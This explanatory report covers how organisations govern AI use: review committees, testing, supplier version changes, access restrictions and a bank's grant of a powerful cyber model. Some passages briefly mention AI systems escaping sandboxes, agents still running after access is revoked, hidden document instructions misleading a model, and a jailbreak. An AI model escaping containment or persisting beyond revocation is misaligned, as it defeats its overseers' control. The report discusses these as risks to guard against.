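In practice, committees lean towards technology and management. Censinet's *AI Adoption Survey Reveals Healthcare's Governance Gap And Drive Toward Agentic Usage* (2025) reports a survey of 51 healthcare organisations by the foundation of CHIME, an association of hospital IT executives. Chief information officers sat on 63% of the committees, and chief medical information officers, who are usually doctors responsible for IT, sat on 45%. Only 25% had anyone in an ethics role. *Bridging the governance gap in health artificial intelligence*, which argues for including nurses' views, reports that a US National Academy of Medicine code of conduct calls for clinicians, data scientists, ethicists and patient representatives.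 A hospital could meet the call for clinicians with doctors alone, although nurses will use many of the tools.

### Power to refuse

At Stanford, HEAL-AI only advises. It sends its report to the Data Science Executive Committee, which decides whether the use goes ahead. The lab says it sometimes helps the organisation refuse. Senior executives sit on the governance committees, as the hospital's chief medical information officer explained in Healthcare Innovation's *Stanford Health Care Focuses on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models* (2026). This means a refusal comes from people who control the money. But executives may also have promised their board an AI strategy, which is a reason to have other people do the ethical assessment.

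In other organisations, the manager buying the tool may make the final decision. Duke-Margolis (2024), a health policy institute at Duke University, describes both arrangements and asks decision-makers to take the review body's recommendations seriously. That request is a weak safeguard when the decision-maker has a budget to spend and has just seen an impressive demonstration. The American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026) takes a firmer position, that governance must include the power to say no.

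The team's place in the organisation also limits what it can do. *A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting* describes a steering committee of radiologists and IT staff under the chair of radiology and the chief information officer. This suits software that reads scans, but such a committee would have little authority to tell the personnel office how to use a general-purpose model. A team that answers only to the chief information officer may also hesitate to stop a project on which that officer's reputation depends. It is safer for the team to report to an executive responsible for quality or risk and to be able to take disputes to the board.

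Hospital pharmacy and therapeutics committees are often advisory on paper too, since their recommendations typically go to the medical staff's leadership for approval. Their practical power comes from the pharmacy, which doesn't normally stock drugs that aren't on the formulary. An AI review team has comparable power only if purchasing won't pay for an unlisted tool and IT won't connect it.

### One request, from form to withdrawal

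A doctor who wants a new drug on the formulary typically fills in a request and declares any financial tie to the manufacturer. A pharmacist then reviews the trials, the adverse effects and the cost, and compares the drug with those the hospital already stocks. The committee can add the drug, add it with restrictions, such as use by infection specialists only, or decline it. Later it reviews whole classes of drugs and removes any that better drugs have replaced. In the meantime, a doctor can usually request an unlisted drug for a particular patient.

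Most of these steps carry over to AI, but the pharmacist starts with much better evidence. A new drug comes with trials in patients with the disease, whereas a language model comes with the supplier's claims and test scores on other people's tasks. The Advisory Board (2025) summarises a survey in which 80% of hospital leaders found suppliers' claims about AI hard to verify without formal governance. The review team therefore has to produce much of the evidence itself.

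If doctors on a general medical ward ask to use a model for discharge summaries, their intake form should state the task, the users, the data the model will see, the systems it will connect to and how the ward does the work now. The most useful answers are often what the next person will do with the output and whether anybody will check it first. Duke University's health system uses a single intake process for all technology decisions and adds oversight when AI is involved, according to healthsystemCIO's *Duke Health Tightens AI Governance, Scales Pilots* (2025). Staff who ask for a new scheduling system therefore don't have to know whether it contains AI.

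The team next assigns a risk tier, which determines how much work the request gets. Stanford's full assessment is called FURM, for fair, useful and reliable models. In *Stanford wields a 'FURM' test on AI*, published by Becker's Hospital Review, a Stanford data scientist says that transcribing a video meeting wouldn't need one. *AI Governance at Stanford*, a slide deck by Magnus, states that every AI system proposed for deployment must have one. The slides cover clinical applications, which may explain the difference. The team can set the tier by asking how bad the worst plausible error would be and how likely someone is to catch it in time. Discharge summaries belong in a high tier, because another doctor may act on one months later and omissions are hard to catch.

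The team tests the tool before anyone relies on it. Duke's process includes a "silent evaluation", in which the model runs on current cases but staff don't act on its output. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* lists this as the phase after model development. For the summaries, the team might take 60 recent discharges, including some in which a doctor had stopped a blood thinner, and generate each summary five times, because the drafts will vary. Doctors would then compare the drafts with the records and with the summaries their colleagues wrote. People leave things out too, so a model with a few omissions could still be an improvement.

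The team should fix the pass mark before it sees the results. *An Acceptance Criteria Framework for Determining the Implementation Fit* criticises FURM because its decision follows a well-informed process, but no specific test of performance determines whether the tool is good enough. Without a pass mark, a team that has spent two months on a popular project can find reasons to accept almost any score. The team should also set a separate limit for serious omissions, because a single average is not enough. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, reviewed 17 studies of generative AI in hospital paperwork and found that good average quality could coexist with serious errors and a lot of checking.

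Approval usually comes with conditions, which can matter more than the choice of model. WellSpan, an American health system, has an AI agent that handles more than 140,000 patient calls a month with no clinician listening. The American Hospital Association notes that WellSpan tightly limits the agent's scope. The review team also names an owner, who answers for the use and can suspend it. A senior doctor on the ward would be a better owner than the IT department, which can't tell a harmless omission from a dangerous one. In the survey that the Advisory Board summarised, 33% of respondents said unclear ownership was slowing their governance work, according to the survey's press release, *U.S. Hospitals Underfund AI Governance as Adoption Accelerates*.

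The entry on the approved list might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Use | Drafting discharge summaries on general medical wards |
| Model and access | One named version, reached only through the hospital's record system |
| Conditions | A doctor checks the medicines against the record before signing; the software cannot send a summary by itself |
| Evidence | 60 discharges, five drafts each, with the date, the pass mark and the result |
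| Owner | A named senior doctor, with a deputy |
| Next review | In six months, or sooner if the model or its connections change |
| Withdrawal | Who can switch the tool off at night, and how the ward will then write its summaries |

At the review date, the team decides whether to renew the entry. Popularity is a poor reason to renew, because in Wang and Wang's studies staff take-up, perceived workload, measured efficiency and safety didn't consistently improve together. A lack of complaints is also weak evidence for renewal. Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, found that users at a university hospital in Brussels sent less feedback once its AI assistant had become routine.

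Withdrawing a model is harder than withdrawing a drug for which the pharmacy has a substitute, because people must go back to doing the model's work themselves. The organisation therefore needs a plan for this before the model fails.

### Uses that nobody can list in advance

The ward's request was easy to process because the doctors could describe the use. Schneider, Abraham and Meske (2024), in *Governance of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Companies*, argue that much use of generative AI is different, because what has to be governed partly takes shape as people use it. In their example, a marketing employee has a model summarise a news article about the company. She refines the prompt over time, turns it into a small application and shares it with colleagues with a click. She has in effect developed and released software, though software isn't part of her job and she may never have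 seen an intake form.

An approved list can deal with this by having broad entries as well as specific ones. When ChatGPT appeared, Stanford didn't know how its staff would use it or whether they would expose patients' data. It built a secure environment, opened it to the whole organisation and watched what people did there. These uses shaped a later tool, ChatEHR, which lets staff ask questions about a patient's record. The hospital also automated tasks that staff kept repeating.

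A broad entry might therefore let all staff draft, summarise and translate inside a secure system, but rule out decisions about individual people and any action in another system. A use that becomes routine or goes beyond those limits needs its own entry. The formulary has no close equivalent, because a hospital would not stock an unfamiliar drug and then wait to see how doctors used it. A broad entry for AI is defensible only if the outer limits are firm and someone actually reviews how staff use the system.

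### When the supplier changes the model

An approval is based on tests of a particular version, and suppliers often replace versions. When they do, the review team's response should depend on what changed. Repeating the whole review every time would leave the team no time for other work, but ignoring the changes would leave products on the list that no longer exist.

| Change | Sensible response |
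|---|---|
| The supplier announces a new version | Rerun the saved test cases before staff move to it, and compare the failures case by case |
| Routine checks suggest a change that the supplier didn't announce | Rerun the tests at once, and suspend high-risk uses if they fail |
| The system gains a new tool, permission or store of confidential data | Carry out a fresh review, even if the model is the same |
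| Staff want the model for another purpose or another group of people | Treat it as a new request |
| The supplier changes how it stores or reuses customers' data | Send the entry back to the privacy and legal members |
| The model contributes to a serious error | Suspend the use, then check other uses that rely on the same ability |

Comparing results case by case catches new failures that could be missed if the average improves. Saved cases make this practical because the team has already done the slow work of choosing them and deciding what a good answer contains. The team should add new cases occasionally, especially after an error.

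A supplier may also retire an old version on its own timetable, and every customer must then switch by that date. The contract should require notice and enough overlap between versions for the team to run its tests. A small customer may not be able to get such a clause, but it can keep high-risk uses off that service or run the model itself. Griot and colleagues' hospital chose to run its own, on a server that cost $400,000 and is also used for research and clinical coding. They estimate that hardware for smaller models adequate for many tasks would cost less than $50,000.

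None of this works unless the organisation knows which model version it has. In the survey of hospital leaders, 37% said their tracking of data inputs and model versions was incomplete.

### What existing programmes report

Duke runs one of the more thoroughly documented programmes. Under Duke AI Health's *New Requirements For Algorithms that Involve Patient Care at Duke*, staff must register every electronic algorithm that may affect patient care. The rule covers machine learning and simple formulas that doctors devised from experience, so nobody can avoid review by arguing that a tool isn't AI. The health system's chief health information officer is one of the oversight committee's two chairs, according to the Research Triangle Regional Partnership's *Duke AI Health*. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* reports that the programme covered 52 models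 when its founders published an account of it.

Another large health system published its decisions on nine applications in *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* (2022). The applications included tools to predict sepsis, detect COVID on chest X-rays and forecast crowding in the emergency department. The health system counted ten deployments, two retirements and one decision not to deploy. It uses "retirement" to mean removing a tool it no longer needs, and keeps this separate from removal for errors or poor performance. This distinction is useful because removals for error show how well the earlier testing worked. Tools that predated the governance process went through a shorter review to join it.

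One refusal among nine applications could come from a careful committee or a lax one. Staff may drop weak ideas before submitting them, and Stanford's ethics team coaches applicants to improve their plans, which should turn some refusals into approvals with conditions. But a committee that approves almost everything would also have a very low refusal rate. To tell the difference, outsiders need the number of requests, the conditions and the removals for error, and few organisations publish all of these. Stanford says it designed its ethical assessment to take no more than 30 days, but that target covers only one part of the process, so it doesn't show how long a final decision takes.

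The Brussels hospital ran a pilot before approving its assistant for general use. It held workshops to learn what doctors wanted, then gave 28 of them an assistant inside the record system for a month. The doctors held 482 conversations with it, and 64% of the doctors used it daily. The hospital then opened it to everyone, and over five months 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations. Griot and colleagues deliberately did not measure clinical outcomes or time saved. The pilot therefore showed that the assistant worked technically and that doctors wanted it, but a review team would need more evidence to decide on a high-risk use.

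US federal agencies must follow Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It requires each major agency to convene an AI governance board under its deputy head. If an AI system's output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety, the agency must test the system beforehand, assess its impact, monitor it and keep it under human oversight. An agency that can't meet these conditions must stop the use unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. Most agencies must also publish a yearly list of their AI uses. The list records uses, not just products, and publishing it lets journalists and the people affected question an entry. A yearly list will still miss many uses, because staff can devise new ones within hours.

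American hospitals have advice rather than a rule. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, the accrediting body, issued guidance with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group. It recommends that people from several disciplines govern AI, and that hospitals manage it according to risk, protect data, be open with patients and monitor it continuously. In May 2026 CHAI published a governance playbook covering eight domains, including suppliers and the organisation's own resources. The two bodies also planned a voluntary certification.

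Hospitals have plenty of advice on AI governance. *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, a systematic review, found 19 governance frameworks, only six of which defined AI governance. *Making shiny objects illuminating* argues that recommendations from groups such as CHAI are not mandatory and may be too idealistic to carry out. Antibiotic stewardship spread with the backing of an accreditation requirement, which the AI guidance lacks.

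### Committees that don't know what is running

In a CHIME survey that Censinet published, 84% of the 51 organisations that responded had an AI steering committee, and five (10%) used automated monitoring to detect AI capabilities in their products. Davis (2026), in *Implementing AI in Academic Medicine*, reports these figures more broadly, saying that 84% of US health systems have a steering committee but only 10% maintain an automated inventory of their AI tools. The respondents are too few to represent the country's health systems, and the 10% figure measures automated monitoring, not automated inventories.

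Detecting AI is a separate job from keeping an inventory of it. A hospital could keep a complete inventory on a spreadsheet without any automated detection, or run a detection tool without recording what it found. Davis discloses that language models helped to research and draft the book, under human review, but a person could easily have made the same mistake.

The original survey still shows a serious problem. About half of the organisations relied on informal discovery to find AI in their products, and about half relied on suppliers' release notes. Only 59% had a documented process that required approval before anyone introduced AI. If 84% had a committee, at least a quarter had one but no written rule that anyone must consult it.

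Censinet's *2026 Healthcare Cybersecurity & AI Benchmarking Study Executive Summary* (2026), a later study of 54 organisations, has better figures on inventories. In that study, 70% had a governance committee and 30% kept an organisation-wide inventory, as Censinet reports elsewhere, while 64% were already trying out or using agents. The 84% and 70% figures for committees come from different surveys of small groups, so the drop doesn't mean that hospitals are disbanding them. Censinet sells risk-management software to hospitals and gains if they worry about missing inventories. Even so, the survey of hospital leaders gave a similar result, with 29% enforcing policies on inventories, model history and sign-off.

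Much of the AI missing from the approved list never passes through an intake form. A supplier adds a summarising button to software that the hospital bought years ago, and it appears after a routine update, with no purchase or request. More than half of the organisations in the 2026 study had no documented way to detect this, according to Kiteworks, a security company. The record system is an important route for such additions. ASTP (2025), the federal health IT office, reports that some 71% of US hospitals used predictive models built into the record system or launched from it in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. A formulary has less of this problem because nearly all of a hospital's drugs come through its pharmacy.

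Organisations can ask suppliers to declare AI features in advance and to deliver them switched off. They can also assign an administrator to read release notes for the few systems that hold the most sensitive data, and search payments and network traffic for tools that staff adopted on their own. These measures should help an organisation find more of the AI it uses, though no trial has tested whether they reduce harm.

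### Slow queues

A committee that reviews everything can also fail by being slow. Elion's *New Report Finds Health Systems Overwhelmed by AI Demand* (2025) draws on interviews with leaders of more than 20 large US health systems and a survey of how their committees operate. Each month, most systems received four to six new AI requests, and half completed fewer than three decisions. Overall, requests outpaced decisions by nearly three to two. Two-thirds of the systems involved at least 15 people in the work, but more than three-quarters had at most two full-time posts dedicated to running it. Elion sells help with assessing health technology, so it has a reason to stress the backlog.

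That ratio soon produces long delays. A team that receives five requests a month and decides two for every three that arrive will decide about 40 of the year's 60. The other 20 will still be waiting at the end of the year, and a request made at that point will wait about six months for a decision. By then the supplier may have replaced the model, and some of the staff who asked for it will be using something else without permission.

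The obvious remedy is to sort requests by risk. If two of those five monthly requests are low-risk and a single reviewer can approve them under a standing rule, the full team receives three a month and can decide them all. This depends on sorting requests correctly, so the team should recheck a few of the fast approvals. The team can also meet more often, as the American Hospital Association recommends, and reuse earlier work when a second ward asks for a tool that the first already has.

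Central control may contribute to the delay. In *Environment scan of generative AI infrastructure for clinical and translational science*, 22 of 36 respondents at US medical research institutions described a centralised, top-down approach to adopting generative AI. A department could safely decide many low-risk requests itself, as long as it recorded its decisions on the common list.

### Organisations without experts

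The Advisory Board reports that large health systems set aside a median of 6.8% of their 2026 IT quality or safety budgets for AI governance and safety, compared with 2.3% at small hospitals. Small hospitals also have smaller budgets. HFMA, an association of healthcare finance managers, surveyed 233 health systems and classed only 18% as having a mature AI programme, meaning an advanced governance structure and a strategy. Most of these were larger systems, though more than a quarter had fewer than 900 beds. Even so, a hospital with 800 beds has far more specialists to call on than a rural clinic or a law firm with six partners.

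In slides for community health centres, published by the New York association CHCANYS, CHAI says the centres have small compliance teams, little bargaining power with suppliers and high staff turnover, and serve patients whom biased AI is more likely to harm. CHAI offers them plain-language templates, registers and checklists. A manager can use a template as a reminder to ask where the data goes, but it won't help her judge whether the supplier's answer is adequate.

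Sharing the expert work would help more. A small hospital could use a larger one's test cases and results, then run a short check on its own patients' records. UPMC Enterprises (2026), the venture arm of a Pittsburgh hospital group, promotes a service that tests AI on de-identified patient data, so that a tool's first trial doesn't disrupt care. Such services could save small organisations much of the cost of testing, but tests on Pittsburgh patients' data can't show how staff in a rural clinic will use the tool.

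Duke-Margolis advises health systems to fit their governance to their resources. For the six-partner law firm, a partner who understands the work and an administrator who controls the accounts may be enough, with an outside adviser for contracts and security. They could approve one secure general-purpose tool for drafting and research, require a lawyer to check every citation, and refuse any use where the model would contact a client or file a document by itself. Their list would fit on one page, and they could review it every quarter. If a supplier then offered an agent that files court papers and neither knew how to test it, they should refuse it until they found someone who did.

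## Restricting who may use a model, and for what

An approved list has no effect on an employee who never reads it, so for each entry the organisation has to decide how much to rely on users to comply. Suppose a hospital approves a model for drafting discharge summaries on condition that the software can't send one by itself. The IT department could state that condition in a policy, remind doctors of it on screen, or remove the software's permission to send anything. Only removing the permission still works when a tired doctor has forgotten the policy and clicked past the reminder.

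### From defaults to bans

The mildest restriction is a default, meaning the setting people get if they do nothing. A city council might give staff an assistant with its connection to shared folders switched off, and let them switch it on from a menu. All staff can still use the connection, but those who don't change the setting won't expose the folders to the assistant.

A reminder at the moment of use goes a little further. If an employee pastes in something that looks like a bank account number, the software shows a warning and offers to remove it. She can dismiss the warning and carry on. (Hospital researchers call such messages prompts, but they have nothing to do with the prompts that users type into a model.)

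If an organisation requires training, it keeps each user's account locked until the user completes a course. Completion shows that the user has seen the rules once, but not that they follow them, so the value of the requirement depends on what the course teaches.

Role-based access ties permission to a job. The sign-on system checks which group a person belongs to, so a radiologist can open the tool that reads scans and a billing clerk can't. Somebody has to keep the groups up to date, or people who change jobs will keep their old permissions. Role checks also do little to control what a tool is used for, because a personnel officer given an account to draft letters can also use it to rank applicants.

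Limits on data and connected tools apply to the software instead of the person. The IT department can give an assistant read-only access, confine it to one folder or disconnect it from outgoing email. These limits hold even if the user makes a mistake or a hidden instruction in a document misleads the model, because they don't depend on anyone noticing the problem. They are especially useful for agents.

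Prior approval lets an expert judge each case individually, which automatic rules do badly, but each review takes up their time and makes somebody wait.

A firm can enforce a ban on a tool by blocking its website. It is much harder to enforce a ban on a use, such as letting a model decide whom to dismiss, because a manager can describe the case to an approved tool without mentioning dismissal.

These restrictions are listed from those that leave users the most choice to those that leave them the least, but a stricter restriction isn't always safer. Disconnecting outgoing email by default may prevent more harm than a ban in a document that nobody opens. Stricter restrictions also cause delay and push some staff towards unapproved tools, so an organisation needs a reason to choose them over looser ones.

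### What on-screen reminders achieved

Two large American trials, known as INSPIRE, give good evidence for softer restrictions. *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Pneumonia* (Gohil, Septimus and colleagues, 2024) reports one, and *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Urinary Tract Infection* (2024), by the same team, reports the other. Doctors often start newly admitted patients on a broad antibiotic, one that also covers resistant bacteria, because the laboratory hasn't yet identified the cause of the infection. Most of these patients would do as well on a narrower drug.

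The trials took place in 59 hospitals belonging to HCA Healthcare, the largest private community hospital system in the United States. The researchers randomly assigned 29 hospitals to the reminders and 30 to ordinary stewardship. In the reminder hospitals, whenever a doctor outside intensive care ordered a broad antibiotic during a patient's first three days, software estimated the patient's risk of a resistant infection. If the risk was below 10%, a message recommended a narrower drug. The doctor could switch to that drug with one click or override the message.

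| | Pneumonia | Urinary infection |
|---|---|---|
| Patients, before and during the intervention | 96,451 | 127,403 |
| Fall in days of broad antibiotics, relative to ordinary stewardship | 28.4% (95% confidence interval 22.2% to 34.1%) | 17.4% (11.2% to 23.2%) |
| Rate ratio | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Average stay, reminders against ordinary stewardship | 7.1 days, against 6.8 | 6.5 days, against 6.3 |
| Average time to intensive care, for patients who went there | 7.1 days, against 6.5 | 7.0 days, against 6.6 |

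The antibiotic figures cover each patient's first three days in hospital, and a day on two broad-spectrum antibiotics counts as two days. The differences in length of stay and time to intensive care were not statistically significant.

These results can't be attributed to the message alone, because the 29 hospitals also had monthly coaching calls instead of quarterly ones, extra education about local resistance, and reports that let stewardship teams see how each doctor prescribed. Gohil and colleagues accept that they can't separate the effects. They suspect the message caused much of the change, because prescribing shifted within three months and education campaigns usually take longer.

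In the pneumonia trial, doctors who saw the message mostly overrode it, switching to a narrower drug for only 12.5% of the patients concerned (591 of 4,718). The bigger change came earlier, in their first orders. They chose a broad drug first for 26.1% of patients, compared with 35.5% in the other hospitals. If they had chosen one as often as doctors in those hospitals, about 2,100 more patients would have started on a broad drug. They may have learned from messages about earlier patients, or the coaching and reports may have changed their habits.

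An organisation that judges an AI warning only by how often staff obey it could scrap a warning that works. It should also track whether staff attempt the risky action less often.

Unlike most AI warnings, the INSPIRE message relied on a trustworthy estimate for the individual patient. The software used more than 50 variables, and fewer than 2% of the pneumonia patients it classed as low-risk later tested positive for resistant bacteria. An organisation rarely has a comparable estimate of the chance that a particular AI summary leaves something out. A standing notice that AI can make mistakes applies equally to every output, so it gives a doctor no reason to check any particular one. Warnings are more promising where software can detect the problem directly, such as an account number in the text or a recipient outside the organisation.

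The hospitals were also volunteers. Of the 138 eligible, 79 declined, so the reminders might achieve less where managers are less keen.

### Approval before use, or review afterwards

*What Is the More Effective Antibiotic Stewardship Intervention* (Tamma, Avdic and colleagues, 2016) compared prior approval with its main alternative, review with feedback after prescribing, at Johns Hopkins Hospital. Two medical teams worked under each system, and after four months the teams swapped. The study covered 1,508 patients who received antibiotics.

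Antibiotic use fell while teams were under review, whether they had it first or second, and stayed roughly level while they were under prior approval. But prior approval did better at the start of treatment:

| Patients whose treatment broke the hospital's guidelines | Prior approval | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 34% | 57% |
| Day 3 | 41% | 36% |

Approval seems to have prevented many poor first choices, while review corrected treatment that was no longer suitable once the doctors knew more. The study was small, took place in one hospital and did not randomise the teams, so the day 3 difference in particular deserves caution. According to NEJM Journal Watch, review can also cover all antibiotic use, not just the drugs on a restricted list.

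Smaller hospitals may not accept strict prior approval. Anderson, Watson and colleagues (2019), in *Feasibility of Core Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions in Community Hospitals*, planned to test it in four hospitals in North Carolina. The hospitals' leaders believed that doctors didn't want anyone restricting their prescriptions, and the hospitals judged strict prior approval infeasible. The researchers settled for a weaker version, which let the patient have the first dose before a pharmacist approved the drug and applied only on weekdays between 7 am and 6 pm.

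Overall antibiotic use didn't fall under the weaker version. Anderson and colleagues found that it did fall when pharmacists reviewed prescriptions after about three days, from 965 days of treatment per 1,000 patient-days the previous year to 925. The pharmacists judged 41% of prescriptions inappropriate at this later review, against 20% at the earlier one. This may be partly because laboratory cultures were available for 53% of patients at the later review and 28% at the earlier one. But late review isn't reliably effective. *Prospective Audit and Feedback by Antibiotic Stewardship Teams to Reduce Antibiotic Overuse*, a trial in ten hospitals, found that reviewing the antibiotics that patients took home didn't reduce overall prescribing at discharge.

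The Cochrane review doesn't show which approach is stronger, because it mostly compared interventions with no intervention. Restriction worked better when combined with help, but only 13 of the 29 time-series studies of restriction it analysed included any. An organisation that requires approval for a model should therefore have the reviewer suggest a safer way to do the job when refusing a request.

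Before the work starts, a reviewer of AI use can read only the applicant's description of it, but afterwards she can read the actual prompts and outputs. Reviewing afterwards therefore makes sense when the organisation can still correct an error, such as a badly worded internal report. Prior approval is best kept for harm that the organisation can't undo, such as a member of staff sending a confidential file to the wrong place.

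### Giving a security team a powerful model

Suppose nine security analysts at a regional bank want to use a model that is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, so that they can find holes in the bank's mobile app before criminals do. If an analyst pointed the model at the live system by mistake, or a thief did so with a stolen password, it could help someone empty customers' accounts. This is a good case for prior approval. The request comes from the head of security's own team, so she shouldn't grant it alone. The bank's review team decides together with the manager who runs the app.

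The grant names the four analysts, out of nine, who will do the work. Each has a separate account so that an investigator can tell from the log who typed a command.

The purpose is to find and confirm weaknesses in the mobile app and the servers behind it. "Security testing" would be too broad, because it could include the systems of the company that processes the bank's card payments, and the bank has no right to attack those. A precise purpose also helps a reviewer compare the log with what the analysts said they would do.

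Access ends after 90 days unless the review team renews it. People who want to keep access must ask again, so nobody has to remember to remove it. At renewal, the team asks how many of the known weaknesses the bank's developers have fixed. If 60 are still unfixed, looking for more may not be the best use of the next three months. The Johns Hopkins results are another reason for an expiry date, since a use that was appropriate at first can gradually become inappropriate.

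The analysts run the model on a separate copy of the app, with invented customers and no route to the live system. Confirming that a flaw is real often means exploiting it, and doing so on the copy harms no real customers. Engineers call this kind of enclosure a sandbox, and it can fail. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance*, writes of a summer of hacks in which AI systems escaped from their sandboxes. The bank should therefore have someone outside the project test the sandbox before the analysts use it, and should keep real passwords and customer records out of it.

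The bank stores every prompt, output and command in a log that the four analysts can't edit. The log will soon reveal unfixed security holes in the bank's app, so few people should be able to read it.

Finally, a named person on call can revoke access at any hour. Disabling four accounts may not be enough, because an agent that one of the analysts started may still be running with its own access keys. The bank can rehearse by starting a harmless job and checking that revoking access stops it.

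### The reviewer's day

The review team approves the bank's project once and doesn't review each request the analysts send to the model. If the analysts sent 200 requests a day and each took six minutes to review, the reviews would take 20 hours a day, which is two and a half people working eight hours without a break. The other rows below show what happens if the bank requires approval less often (all figures are illustrative).

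| What needs approval | Number | Time for each | Reviewers' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request to the model | 200 a day | 6 minutes | 20 hours a day |
| Every test that touches a live system | 4 a day | 30 minutes | 2 hours a day |
| Every new project | 2 a week | 90 minutes | 3 hours a week |

Six minutes per review is probably too low an estimate. Anderson and colleagues found that pharmacists in the North Carolina hospitals typically spent 5 to 19 hours a week on reviews, depending on the hospital, but reached only 31% of eligible patients. The totals work out at about 13 patients a week per hospital, so a review took far longer than six minutes. The hospitals' rules also covered only three types of antibiotic.

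A reviewer with 200 requests to clear, most of them ordinary, would also soon stop reading them properly and approve them out of habit. Her review would still delay the analysts but would no longer provide any protection.

Whether the time is well spent depends on how often a review prevents harm, and how much. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and the bank's reviewer always catches it, then at six minutes a request she spends 100 hours for each one she stops. That might be justified to prevent an outage of the payment system, but it would be far too much to prevent a clumsy email.

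Reviewing every step is even less practical with an agent, which can take hundreds of steps in the time a person needs to read one. Approval suits a few decisions with serious consequences, such as starting a project, connecting a live system or adding a new store of confidential data. For everything else, the bank relies on the limits built into the test environment and on checking samples from the log.

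### Conditions that suppliers impose

The bank's analysts may also need the supplier's permission. In a trusted-access programme, an AI developer gives vetted people or organisations capabilities that it withholds from general users. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, one such programme, in February 2026. By April it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026). Customers in the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer security requests than the ordinary model and can examine a compiled program without its source code.

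Much of the benefit to these customers is that the model refuses fewer requests. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tunes GPT-5.5-Cyber for more permissive security workflows* (2026) reports that when GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May, OpenAI said it was meant to be more permissive on security work than ordinary GPT-5.5, but not significantly more capable. OpenAI recommended that most security teams start with the ordinary model under trusted access. If a bank restricts the special version, the standard one therefore still has much the same skills, though it refuses more requests.

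The programme is now part of a wider scheme called Daybreak, which has two tiers. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* advises most organisations to start with Daybreak Blue, for defensive work on their own systems. Daybreak Red covers more advanced work and needs separate approval.

Several of OpenAI's conditions affect how a customer organises itself. An applicant must describe its security skills and the defensive work it wants to do, and OpenAI reviews the request before granting access. The work must concern systems that the customer owns, operates or has explicit permission to test. The customer also needs a list of approved users and a limit on usage or spending, according to OpenAI's troubleshooting guide. Its own administrator then switches on access for particular people or software projects.

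The Ukrainian trade magazine Компьютерное Обозрение, in *OpenAI представила GPT-5.5-Cyber та фреймворк Trusted Access for Cyber*, reported that from 1 June 2026 everyone in the programme would also need a login that resists phishing, the theft of passwords through fake messages and websites. An organisation could meet this condition by confirming that its own sign-on system resists phishing. The magazine regards stolen accounts as the main remaining risk, since a thief would gain access to the permissive model.

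The bank could copy much of its own grant into the application to OpenAI. OpenAI checks the organisation, but it can't know which of the nine analysts is careless or whether the app's manager agreed to the test, so the bank still has to choose who uses the model.

Supplier conditions can also conflict with the customer's other rules. OpenAI warned in April that its more permissive models might come with limits on zero data retention, an arrangement in which the supplier keeps none of a customer's prompts. OpenAI wants to see how customers use these models so that it can detect misuse. But the bank's prompts will contain its source code and descriptions of security flaws it hasn't fixed. Its privacy and legal staff would have to decide whether the extra capability is worth letting the supplier keep that material.

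OpenAI has since added a stronger model, GPT-6 Cyber. In *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, Shao (2026) reports that OpenAI announced it on 5 November 2026, initially for a small number of approved customers because of the danger of misuse. According to Johnson, OpenAI said it had trained the model to be more cautious about what a user intends. Johnson also describes stricter safeguards against misuse. Approved customers will therefore probably still get some refusals.

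An organisation can use a model too heavily for anyone to approve each request. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* (2026) puts NATO's use, as part of its work with the company, at up to 300 billion tokens in a month.

Anthropic initially restricted access to Claude Mythos, a model known for its ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software, by offering it through Project Glasswing. *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels* (Gold, 2026) describes the project as a tightly controlled consortium. The supplier has already decided that organisations outside such a group may not use the model, however good their own safeguards are.

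### The suspension of June 2026

An organisation can also lose a supplier's permission to use a model suddenly. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to block every foreign national, including some Anthropic employees, from using its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said the only way to comply in time was to disable both models for all customers, so American customers lost access too, although the order didn't target them.

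This account comes from Krikorian's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* (2026). Krikorian isn't a neutral observer, because he is chief technology officer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and had early access to Mythos. He reports that the government used its export powers and that its letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic said the evidence it received was a verbal account of a narrow jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) that also worked on other public models, but David Sacks said Anthropic had refused to fix it. Krikorian points out that outsiders can't tell from public information who is right.

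He objects less to the power to switch off a model than to the absence of rules for using that power. He wants a stated threshold, written reasons, a way to contest the decision and an independent check. An organisation could apply the same standard when it revokes access. The bank's on-call officer may have to act first and explain later, but she should record why she acted, and the analysts should be able to ask someone else to review the decision.

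The episode also shows why the bank needs to know who its users are. Anthropic presumably had no quick way to separate foreign nationals from other users, so it shut down access for everyone when the order covered only some of them. A bank with four named accounts can suspend one analyst and let the other three continue, but if its records showed only "security team", it would have to suspend all four.

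The bank can lose access to a model without notice, so it needs a fallback ready, ideally a second model that it has already tested on the same work. It should also store its findings in its own systems, so that it still has the list of holes if it loses the model in the middle of a project.

### How widely defenders should have access

OpenAI argues for giving defenders wide access. In April 2026 it was opening its programme to vetted government bodies at every level, and Sasha Baker, its head of national security policy, told Gold that help shouldn't go only to the biggest companies. It also planned to include hospitals, school districts and water utilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies* (2026). In September, OpenAI offered access to the government of Ukraine to protect civilian infrastructure. Attackers also target organisations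 too small to join a consortium, so a scheme limited to consortium members leaves many likely victims without the tool.

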